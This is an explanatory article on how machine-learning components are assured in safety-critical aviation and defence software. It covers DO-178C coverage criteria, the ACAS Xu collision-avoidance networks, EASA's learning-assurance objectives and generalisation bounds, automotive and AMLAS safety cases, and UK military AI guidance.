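# Assuring machine-learning components in safety-critical and defence software

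## How safety-critical software is assured, and why learned functions do not fit

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the code that flies an airliner, brakes a car or guides a missile. Before it enters service, its developers have to give an authority enough evidence to justify confidence that the system meets its safety requirements. Engineers call this assurance. The established methods assume that people decided what each piece of the software should do, wrote that down, and then wrote code to match.

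A neural network learns to find a runway in a camera image from data, without an engineer writing the rules. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A machine-learning component is a part of a larger system that gets its input-output behaviour from this kind of training. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists possible uses in aircraft: spotting debris on runways, reading airport signs, taxiing and landing by camera, diagnosing faults, recognising controllers' speech and avoiding collisions.

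*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the development of a machine-learning component into four stages. Engineers collect and label data, train a model on part of it, check the model on data it has not seen, and then build it into the system. After that, they can either freeze the weights and make any improvements in a new version that they train and check on the ground, or let the component keep learning, so that its weights change during operation. Once the weights change, the test results describe an earlier version of the model. The usual safety case therefore covers only frozen models, and Dmitriev and colleagues leave adaptive models out of theirs.

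### From hazards to levels

Safety work starts with the vehicle and gets to the software later. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the usual order: identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how harmful each is, devise safeguards, and then write safety requirements for the hardware and software. In aviation, the harm a failure could do determines a grade, which sets how much evidence the developer must produce. The general term for such a grade is an integrity level.

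*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists the harm classes for large airliners. The matching software levels, A to E, come from DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software.

| Failure condition | Effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
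| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation needed | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the figure of one in a billion comes from. Aircraft systems accounted for roughly four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the target for all systems together became less than one, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives 10⁻⁹. The figure therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA also rules out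 any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, however low the calculated probability of that failure.

Level A refers to the rigour with which software was developed and checked, although people often read it as a measured failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Engineers can measure how quickly pumps and relays wear out, but a software fault is a design mistake, present in every copy from the first day. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide by NASA, FAA and industry engineers, states that the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not apply to software, and that any conclusion about software quality is risky unless testers have tried every possible input. The FAA accepts that testing everything can be impossible or impractical for complex systems. Its guidance lets developers use development assurance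 instead, which bases confidence on how they specified, built and checked the product, with more rigour where failure would do more harm.

### The chain of evidence in DO-178C

DO-178C specifies what that rigour involves. Developers start from a system requirement, for example that the aircraft must warn its crew of converging traffic in time to avoid it. They derive high-level software requirements from it, then low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. They then write the source code and build the executable program from it. Every link must be traceable in both directions, so that an assessor can find which requirement a line of code serves and which code and tests belong to a requirement.

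Testers derive the tests from the requirements, never from the code. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that a tester who starts from the code tends to accept whatever it outputs as correct, and has no way to notice a requirement that the programmer forgot. But tests drawn from requirements may never run code that no requirement calls for, so developers record which parts of the program are exercised while the tests run. This record is called structural coverage. Unexercised code points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that should not be there.

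The required test coverage depends on the software's level. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

As an invented example, a system might sound an alert if it is armed and the other aircraft is either close or closing fast. These three conditions allow eight combinations, of which modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires testing four.

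| Test | Armed | Close | Closing fast | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the system is armed, and the alert changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate "close" in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate "closing fast". If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", one test with all three conditions true and another with all three false would satisfy level B for this decision but miss the mistake, which test 1 would catch.

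A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. NASA lets its engineers test every combination where they can and has them use MC/DC where they cannot. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logic expressions in five level A avionics units from 1995. About 80% of the expressions had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years, while the minimum of 37 tests for MC/DC would take less than half a second.

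Running fewer tests can miss errors. If the programmer had coded "close or closing fast, but not both", all four tests above would still pass with complete coverage, but the alert would stay silent for an aircraft that is both close and closing fast. MC/DC provides good evidence about code but falls well short of proof, and its value depends on the behaviour being written into the program's decisions.

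### Collision avoidance, from rules to table to network

Airborne collision avoidance shows what happens when the behaviour moves elsewhere. The system in service is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose full version, TCAS II, has been compulsory on certain commercial aircraft in the United States since 1993. It tracks nearby aircraft by their transponders and gives two kinds of warning, which Wagner (2026) described to the US accident investigation board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. A traffic advisory alerts the pilots to a possible threat. A resolution advisory orders a climb, a descent or another vertical manoeuvre, and pilots train to obey it at once. According to a 2024 FAA presentation cited by the aviation news outlet The Air Current, the risk of midair collision has fallen by 90%, partly because of TCAS.

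*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the rules TCAS follows. The logic extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates the time to closest approach and the miss distance. If both are small, it models a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing the pilot five seconds to react, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the gentlest vertical rate that gives enough separation. Many special rules handle sensor noise, several intruders and pilots who respond oddly, but they did not cover every case. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, despite a TCAS instruction to climb, and the TCAS logic did not reverse its instruction to the other aircraft. Engineers later changed the logic to handle that case.

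ACAS X, the successor, replaces the rules with a table. Its designers write a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, then assign a very large penalty to a near collision and small ones to disturbing the crew or reversing an advisory. A computer works backwards from the moment of collision and calculates the expected penalty of each possible advisory for each combination of positions and speeds on a grid. In flight, the system estimates the current situation once a second, looks it up in the table, and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. The designers can change the logic by loading a new table, without changing the code.

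ACAS Xa is the airliner version of the ACAS X family of systems. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, ACAS Xa was approved for European airspace but nobody had deployed it, and a manufacturer expected no airliner use before about 2035 unless Congress forces earlier adoption. US accident investigators have asked for a mandate since the January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people.

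ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, adds left and right turns, and its table for horizontal manoeuvres is where the neural networks come in. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe it. Seven quantities define an encounter:

- the distance to the intruder
- the angle at which it lies
- its heading relative to the aircraft's own
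- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The grid has 120 million points, each with a score for each of five advisories. Storing these 600 million numbers takes more than 2 GB, even after the designers reduced the original table by a factor of 180. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and a version under 120 MB would fit on existing ones. Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores, which reduced the storage to 2.4 MB. In simulations of millions of encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, probably because it smooths over the jumps between grid points.

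The certified logic is still the lookup table, and the networks are a research proposal. They have nevertheless become a standard test case because they are small and their intended behaviour is known. The tables can also be compressed without networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) uses a branching diagram that merges repeated patterns and gives exactly the original advisory at every grid point.

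### Where the chain breaks

A TCAS rule fits the DO-178C chain well enough because it has a written requirement and branches that coverage can measure. In ACAS X, most of the behaviour is in the table rather than the code, and a program that looks up a number has few branches whatever the numbers are. But an engineer can still pick one entry, see which encounter it belongs to, and argue about whether the advisory is right.

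In a neural network, no low-level requirement corresponds to an individual weight. The ACAS Xu networks that researchers most often use are a set of 45, each with five inputs, six layers of 50 artificial neurons, five outputs and 13,000 weights. No single weight represents an encounter, a speed or a rule, and changing almost any one of them shifts the scores for a great many encounters at once. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot meet the traceability objectives.

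Code coverage fails in a different way, because it is easy to achieve but nearly worthless. The code for one of these networks multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results, replaces negative sums with zero, and repeats this for the next layer. The only significant decision in the code is whether a sum is negative. A single encounter passes through 300 neurons, some with positive sums and some with negative ones, so one test will normally execute every statement and take the decision both ways. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage. A network with random weights would almost certainly reach the same coverage. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues make the same criticism of MC/DC in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, and add that perfect coverage of the code reveals little about how a network responds to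 rare inputs. Researchers have proposed measures that count neurons instead of statements, but the value of these measures is disputed.

DO-178C has a category for configuration data, but a developer who treated a network's weights as such data would have to verify all the behaviour that results from them. This is feasible for a short list of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues judge it impossible for a large network.

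For many learned components, the requirements at the top of the chain are weak too. Nobody can write a complete requirement for what counts as a car in an image. The National Academies go further, arguing that the data specify what a learned component should do, and that this specification is always incomplete because no data set holds every possible input. The ACAS Xu networks are unusual in avoiding this problem, because the lookup table is their specification.

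The industry acknowledged the mismatch in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021). In it, a joint committee of SAE, a US-based engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE assessed whether existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems suit the way developers build machine-learning systems. The committee also outlined what a new standard would have to contain. Dmitriev and colleagues note that the document identifies gaps without going through the individual objectives, and they go through those for level D themselves. They treat the trained network as the low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the missing traceability is not a problem at that level.

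*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extends the same idea to level C, where those objectives do apply. It relies on tests to show that the networks comply with the high-level requirements, and it excludes statement coverage of the network code as unrepresentative. This is an honest reading of the standard, but it does not reduce what has to be shown. If the network is its own detailed specification, checking the code against it shows only that the computer runs the network correctly. The evidence that the network does the right thing must then come almost entirely from tests of its behaviour.

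### What a test of a frozen network can establish

Black-box testing checks only the outputs a component gives for chosen inputs, while white-box verification also uses its code, structure or weights. Hayhurst and colleagues avoid both terms because they distract from the link between tests and requirements. But the distinction matters in practice for learned components, because a buyer may be able to run a supplier's network without being allowed to inspect its internals.

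The tester needs a test oracle, a source of the correct output for a given input. The ACAS Xu networks have an excellent one in the lookup table they approximate, but a runway detector relies on labels that people drew on images, which can contain mistakes. The tester also needs to know the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the component is meant to work. The National Academies give the example of a driver assistance system meant only for freeways, in daylight and good weather. A car with such a system needs an onboard way to detect fog, and a learned vision system used for this will sometimes be wrong.

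A frozen neural network is a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, so the same input normally gives the same output. The literature often cites non-determinism as a reason networks are hard to test, which is mostly a mistake for frozen networks. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) lists their "non-deterministic nature" among the obstacles to verifying them, and Boniol and colleagues write that networks give no deterministic guarantees on their outputs. Training does involve chance, and two training runs will produce two different networks, but only one of them goes into the aircraft. Some systems, including language models, pick their outputs partly at random, and developers can switch that off. Parallel processors may add numbers in varying order and so round them differently, which could change an advisory when two scores are almost equal, but engineers can keep the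 order constant.

A tester who can read the branches in rule-based code can predict which other inputs will follow the same path as the one just tested. Testers cannot do this with a neural network, so to extend a result to untested inputs, they have to assume that the network behaves smoothly between the tested points. The National Academies warn that this assumption does not hold for some learning algorithms.

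Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the table on 92 to 99% of points where its advisory was "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70% of points where it called for a turn. Some of that gap may come from the tables and not the networks, since Boniol and colleagues describe a larger set of tables than the one Julian and colleagues compressed. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94% agreement on turns for their own network. Still, because "clear of conflict" fills a large part of the table, a tester who drew encounters evenly from the grid would mostly test points where the networks do well, and the average would hide the errors on encounters that need a turn.

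## What civil standards ask of machine-learning components

The DO-178C chain does not work for the learned part of a system, so aviation authorities need another kind of evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, calls its approach learning assurance. Instead of tracing code to requirements, developers show how they chose the data, trained the model and checked the result. EASA gives the details in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, last completed as Issue 02 in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems share tasks with one. EASA will not yet accept components that keep learning in service.

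The concept paper is guidance, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed at this stage. EASA can still make parts of it binding on a particular manufacturer through special conditions, which are extra requirements for one product whose new features the ordinary rules do not cover. It already applies its concept papers to certification projects this way. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, note that the guidance covers only minor and major failure conditions, which correspond to software levels D and C. It therefore excludes any component whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

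### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw software development as a V. Requirements run down the left side in increasing detail, the code is at the bottom, and tests run up the right side. For machine learning, EASA adds a second V, making a W. The first half covers training and ends with a model that works on the developers' computers. The second half covers implementation, which turns that model into a program on the aircraft.

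*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example. Helicopters have no onboard weight sensor, so operators add up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload, using pessimistic assumptions. The researchers, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, trained a network to estimate the weight during takeoff. Its input is 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each recorded 25 times at half-second intervals, for a total of 350 numbers. They assumed the function would need level C.

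Developers begin by writing down what the system requires of the component. EASA's list includes safety, security, function, interfaces, how the component will detect unfamiliar inputs, and what data it will record in service. Valot and colleagues set statistical requirements for the weight estimator. Its average error must stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, and its estimates must account for more than 80% of the variation in the true weight. They could not specify the right output for a given input, as a conventional requirement can, because no known formula links the flight parameters to the weight.

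Developers also define the operational design domain by listing its parameters, their ranges, and any range that depends on another parameter. They can make this domain narrower than the whole system's if the model performs poorly in some conditions. The weight estimator's domain has lower and upper limits for each flight parameter, and extra rules exclude regions where data are scarce or the model performs poorly. A separate function marks the estimate as invalid when the inputs fall outside the domain.

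Developers use three separate data sets. They fit the weights on the training set, compare candidate models on the validation set, and save the test set for the final check. In safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the other two. If the model fails the final check and the developers improve it, they may need a new test set. This can be expensive, but a team that keeps testing on the same set may eventually pass by luck.

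EASA wants the data to be complete and representative. One way to check completeness is to divide the domain into small boxes and count the data points in each, but the number of boxes quickly becomes unmanageable. Splitting each of the helicopter's 14 parameters into just three ranges gives nearly 4.8 million boxes, even before considering the 25 time steps. EASA accepts that assessing completeness takes several methods and a lot of expert judgement. To check whether data are representative, developers can compare their distribution with the one they expect in service. For images, EASA warns that comparing simple properties such as brightness may be too shallow, since nobody can list every possible background.

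During training, developers record the model's architecture, the learning algorithm, the settings and the results. They must show that they can reproduce the training, and they analyse how much the result depends on chance or on small changes in the data. They then measure the trained model's performance on the test set and pass the figures to the people doing the safety assessment. Further tests cover sensor noise, edge cases, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs chosen to provoke errors. EASA also asks for performance results that cover all pairs of domain parameters, but not for larger combinations.

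Testing cannot show that a component meets every one of these demands. Valot and colleagues require the estimate to change by less than a thousandth of its range when every input rises by the smallest step the computer can represent. This must hold for every possible combination of inputs, and a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them.

In the implementation half, engineers remove anything needed only for training, convert the model to a format that suits the aircraft's computer, and develop the code under the ordinary software rules. They then repeat the tests of performance, stability and robustness on the installed version, and check that the data and tests together cover the whole domain.

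### Generalisation bounds and tests against requirements

EASA numbers its objectives, and LM-04 is one of the hardest to meet. It requires developers to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", which means stating how far the model's error in service could differ from its error during development. The statement takes the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where *G* is the gap between the two error rates, ε is the largest acceptable gap, and δ is the accepted chance that the statement is wrong.

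The concept paper gives a classic formula for such a bound:

G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. A more flexible model needs more data, because it can fit its examples by memorising them.

The formula gives loose bounds for neural networks. One of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has 13,000 weights. If *d* equals that number, though it is probably higher, then with a million training examples and δ at 1%, the error rate in service could be 26 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing this gap to one point would take about 1.6 billion examples, more than 13 times the number of points in the ACAS Xu table. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless developers have an unreasonable amount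 of data.

For now, EASA accepts a bound calculated from the test set instead. The test examples played no part in choosing the weights, so this bound does not depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 independent test examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence.

Valot and colleagues take a similar approach for the weight estimator. They require at least a 99% probability that the average error across the whole domain is within 5% of the average measured on the test set. If the measured error is 3% of the maximum weight, the true average should be no more than 3.15%. This only works if the test flights resemble future flights. The requirement also limits only the average error, so a few estimates could still be badly wrong.

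EASA's LM-10 requires developers to verify the trained model against its requirements and confirm that their tests cover every requirement. IMP-11 requires the same for the installed component. Developers have to run the component on the type of computer used in the aircraft, and then inside its subsystem, connected to the sensors that feed it. EASA "recommends" requirements-based tests for LM-10 but calls them "necessary" for IMP-11.

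These two objectives add more when the requirements are specific. If a requirement specifies the correct advisory for a given encounter, each test has a right answer and a failure points to a particular fault. But if the requirement is an average error, as for the weight estimator, verifying it involves little more than running the test set again.

### Why the installed program must match the trained model

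Most of the evidence from the training half of development describes the model as it runs in the training software. That evidence applies to the program installed on the aircraft only if the program computes the same function, or one close enough that the results still hold. EASA's objective IMP-06 therefore requires developers to verify that conversion, optimisation and coding have not harmed the model's properties.

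Small differences arise easily because computers round numbers. On a computer that kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 101. A network adds up thousands of products, and another processor or compiler may add them in a different order. It may also keep extra digits in intermediate results, or use a different approximation for functions such as exponentials. Engineers sometimes switch to less precise numbers to save memory and time.

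Developers could repeat every check on the installed version, or they could reverse-engineer the training software and reproduce each of its operations. Valot and colleagues (2025) propose a less laborious method, which gives the implementation an error budget. If the average error must not exceed 3% of the maximum weight and the trained model's average error is 2.8%, the installed version will stay within the limit as long as none of its outputs differs from the trained model's by more than 0.2% of the maximum weight. The researchers work out similar budgets for other common measures.

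This calculation covers only the inputs on which someone has compared the two versions. For more confidence, developers have to specify the computation in greater detail. Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail:

- The mathematical formulas alone.
- The number format as well, such as 64-bit or 8-bit.
- The order of every elementary operation.
- How the hardware and compiler carry out and round each operation, so that the outputs match bit for bit.

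Each level reduces the possible differences but takes more work. Valot and colleagues found that installed versions of several industrial models could keep the properties of the trained ones even at reduced precision.

The helicopter team chose the strictest level and required outputs identical to the trained model's. They also replaced some functions inside the network with simple clipping, which runs faster and keeps intermediate values within known limits. They store the weights separately from the code so that they can retrain the model without changing the program. New weights change the model's behaviour, so the developers would still have to test its performance again. An exact copy also keeps every mistake of the trained model, so matching outputs are not evidence that the model was right.

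### Drafts and rules on the way

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards; symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge; and Level 3, for systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA still described the document as a proposal in September.

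*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares some of the objectives in the two versions. The objective to verify the trained model against its requirements (LM-10) keeps almost the same wording. Two new objectives cover the same check on the installed component (IMP-11).

The bigger change is to LM-04, which EASA splits in two. The first part requires a bound before testing, which Christensen and colleagues consider not yet achievable for large networks. The second requires evidence after training, which developers can get from tests, or from checking every possible input when there are few enough. Issue 02 already had a separate objective for checking the predicted bounds on test data, so the split mainly clarifies which part is feasible.

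According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, EASA could also lower a component's required assurance level by one step if developers show that it makes operations safer overall. This would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. Until now, certification has considered only the harm a failure could do, without giving credit for accidents that a system prevents.

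Formal rules are being developed separately. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but it affects aircraft mainly through aviation rules that EASA helps to write. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI based on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the consultation would last three months, and Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026) said it was due to close in February 2026. Unmanned Airspace also reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would write the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

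There is little evidence of what happened next. In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described the notice as a proposal, reported no outcome from the consultation and did not mention a second notice.

The joint EUROCAE and SAE committee that earlier listed the gaps in existing standards is writing an industry standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard covers models that developers train in advance on labelled examples and then freeze. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. That August, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to its presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but it missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft, with target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and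 June 2027 for the supporting information and example uses.

After publication, authorities would still have to recognise the standard as an acceptable way to comply with their rules, as they have with DO-178C, before it became binding. In the United States, the FAA has a 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, which Christensen and colleagues also class as initial guidance.

### Road vehicles and safety cases

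In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, voluntary guidance on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO must eventually turn into a full standard or withdraw. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics and software, and on ISO 21448, which covers functions that can cause harm without any fault. ISO 21448 matters a great deal for learned components, because a pedestrian detector that misses someone in low sun may be working exactly as its developers built it.

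For such a detector, developers would start from what the car has to do, such as brake in time for a person in the road, and work out how far away the detector must find the person and how many camera images in a row it can afford to miss. They would then analyse what could cause misses, such as glare, rain or a parked van, and specify data that include these conditions. They would use the test results to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and would have to justify the acceptable error rate themselves. They would keep checking that argument once the cars are on the road.

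AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published in 2021, is a method for writing this kind of argument. It is guidance for any industry. The result is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The work has six stages:

1. Scoping: the team describes the system and its environment, and decides which of the system's safety requirements fall to the learned component.
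2. Safety requirements: they turn these into measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness.
3. Data: they specify and collect data for training, internal testing and final verification, and justify why the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Learning: they train the model, test it internally, and record their choices.
5. Verification: they check the model against its safety requirements with data that the developers did not use, and with mathematical proof where possible.
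6. Deployment: they integrate the model, test it within the system, and plan how to handle wrong outputs and how to notice when the original assumptions stop holding.

For each stage, the team writes down why its evidence supports the safety claim. An assessor can then challenge a particular step, for instance by asking whether data from dry roads support a claim about wet ones. AMLAS is similar in scope to the training half of EASA's process, but goes into less detail on whether the installed program matches the trained model.

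### What an outsider can check

EASA has considered what should happen when a manufacturer buys a model that someone else trained. The buyer must assemble a test set, confirm that the model suits the intended function, and switch off any functions it will not use. For most training objectives, including the generalisation bounds, the buyer can rely on the supplier's documentation. If the documentation is not good enough, those objectives apply in full, and a buyer without the training data would struggle to meet them.

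When a supplier delivers a finished program that it has already verified on a computer like the aircraft's, the buyer does not have to test the trained model separately but still has to meet the objectives for the installed version. One of these is to show that implementation has not harmed the model's properties, which is hard without access to the original model.

The table sorts the main demands by the access an outsider needs to check them, assuming the outsider knows the component's requirements and operational design domain and has a test oracle.

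| Demand | What an outsider can check by running the component | What needs the developer's data, records or weights |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in the domain | Error rate on newly collected test data | Whether older test data were also used in training |
| Tests against requirements (LM-10, IMP-11) | Each requirement that has a testable output | Requirements on the training process |
| Generalisation bound (LM-04) | A bound based on independent test data | A bound based on the training data and type of model |
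| Stability and robustness | Behaviour at the tested inputs | Proof for all the inputs in a region |
| Detection of inputs outside the domain | Whether the component flags chosen examples | Whether the limits match the training data |
| Data quality | Nothing directly | Origin, labels, completeness and separation of the data sets |
| Reproducible training | Nothing | Training data, settings and records |
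| Match between trained and installed model (IMP-06) | Nothing without the trained model's outputs | The trained model, or its recorded outputs on the same inputs |

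## What defence authorities ask of machine-learning components

The civil rules mostly do not apply to military use. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sells the same product to civilian customers, the Act covers the civilian use. Defence authorities set their own requirements, although they borrow a good deal from civil guidance.

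### The UK's two aviation notices

In the UK, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) regulates the safety of military aircraft. It published notices on AI in February 2024 and October 2025, and described the difficulty of assuring AI differently in each.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024) covered systems that directly influence an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. It described AI as "inherently non-deterministic", so developers would have to show that these systems were reliable, robust and able to fail safely. A footnote to that phrase quoted an earlier policy statement, but that statement concerned a separate problem, AI's unpredictability in new and challenging environments. Frozen networks are normally deterministic, but nobody can foresee what they will do with an input that testers have not tried,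 and repeating old tests does not help.

No suitable standards for machine-learning components existed in 2024. The UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA) told developers to keep following its existing principles, which require risks to life to be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. It also told them to support their safety arguments with rigorous trials.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) drops the word "non-deterministic". It treats AI as another way to develop a system, one that needs enough evidence of the right type, like any other. The main differences it identifies are in the low-level requirements and their verification, which is where the DO-178C chain breaks for neural networks. This is a better diagnosis than non-determinism, but *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, still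 says that certification frameworks cannot accommodate the "non-deterministic failure modes" of AI.

Developers now have to set performance targets for the conditions in which the component will work, then show that it meets them with confidence that matches the risk of failure. A function that controls an engine would need much stronger evidence than one that suggests a fuel-saving route, though the notice gives no figures for either.

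If the component replaces or supports existing software or a human decision, developers may be able to argue that its performance is "globally at least equivalent". Suppose a lookout misses 8 obstacles in 1,000 and a learned detector misses 5. The detector is better overall, even if 3 of its 5 misses are obstacles that any lookout would have seen. An overall comparison can therefore hide new kinds of failure. It also depends on knowing how well the old arrangement worked, and few organisations have measured how often their people make mistakes.

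The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) recommends that early uses rely on models trained on large, high-quality data sets and then kept fixed during integration and during use within a defined operational design domain. A safety-related system that keeps adapting would bring "significant certification challenges". The MAA also wants designers to make the learned component less critical wherever practicable, for example by adding conventionally developed safety monitors. It does not accept testing as a substitute for development assurance.

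The notice is guidance and leaves much of the detail to negotiation. For a certified aircraft, the applicant raises a formal review item and agrees the approach to assurance with the MAA. The notice lists possible starting points: EASA's concept paper, AMLAS, objectives from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, and the standard that EUROCAE and SAE are still writing.

Uncrewed aircraft that do not need certification get scrutiny in proportion to the danger they pose to defence staff and the public. If such an aircraft uses an adaptive system, the MAA expects gaps in the evidence and suggests compensating for them with safety nets, manual overrides, kill switches or limits on how crews operate the aircraft.

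### What the Ministry of Defence requires

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers every UK defence project that includes AI, from weapons to office software. It separates what teams must do from what they should do. Its cover note describes it as an aiming point, because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

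JSP 936 accepts that machine learning often breaks traceability at the low-level requirements. Developers must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. For a detector that has to find people within 50 metres of a vehicle, they might show that the data include people at every distance up to 50 metres, in all the light and weather conditions in the domain, and that the training method can learn from such data. This is a reasonable replacement for traceability, but a weaker one, because good data and a sound method only make the right behaviour likely. Whether training succeeded can only be judged from the finished model's performance.

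Like EASA, the ministry requires three separate data sets, and it reserves the third, the verification data, for a separate verification team. This data should come from a separate collection effort where possible, and should include cases inside the domain, on its edges and outside it. Verification must cover the whole domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. Developers must also show that the component behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain.

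An enemy may choose the inputs to a defence system, a difficulty that most civil systems face less often. A camouflage pattern or false radar return that is very rare in peacetime data may be common on the first day of a war. JSP 936 therefore requires assurance to cover reasonably foreseeable departures from the domain, including those that an adversary causes.

The Ministry of Defence uses the term "assurance risk" for the uncertainty that comes from imprecise requirements, lost traceability, complexity and unpredictable behaviour. Where this risk is too high, teams must not use AI. Otherwise, they can accept some wrong outputs as long as the whole system remains safe. They can also argue that the risk is no greater than with the technology or people that the AI replaces, for example when it takes over route planning from a human.

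JSP 936 applies to the ministry's own teams, while Def Stan 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), applies to contractors. The ministry writes the standard into contracts and can tailor it to each one. It requires contractors to produce a safety case and to trace every safety requirement in both directions. For machine learning, it allows that they may be unable to trace requirements through to the software. They must then preserve the intent of the requirement, record their approach in the safety management plan, and provide "alternative arguments". The standard does not specify which arguments would be good enough, but JSP 936's combination of algorithm and data is one candidate.

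Contractors also have to look for evidence that the system is unsafe, and to use diverse evidence so that one mistake does not invalidate the whole argument. Both requirements suit learned components well. A test set, a simulation and a flight trial can each have blind spots, but they are unlikely to share all of them unless they rely on the same data. When an autonomous system does something unexpected, engineers have to find out whether the behaviour is part of the design or a sign of danger.

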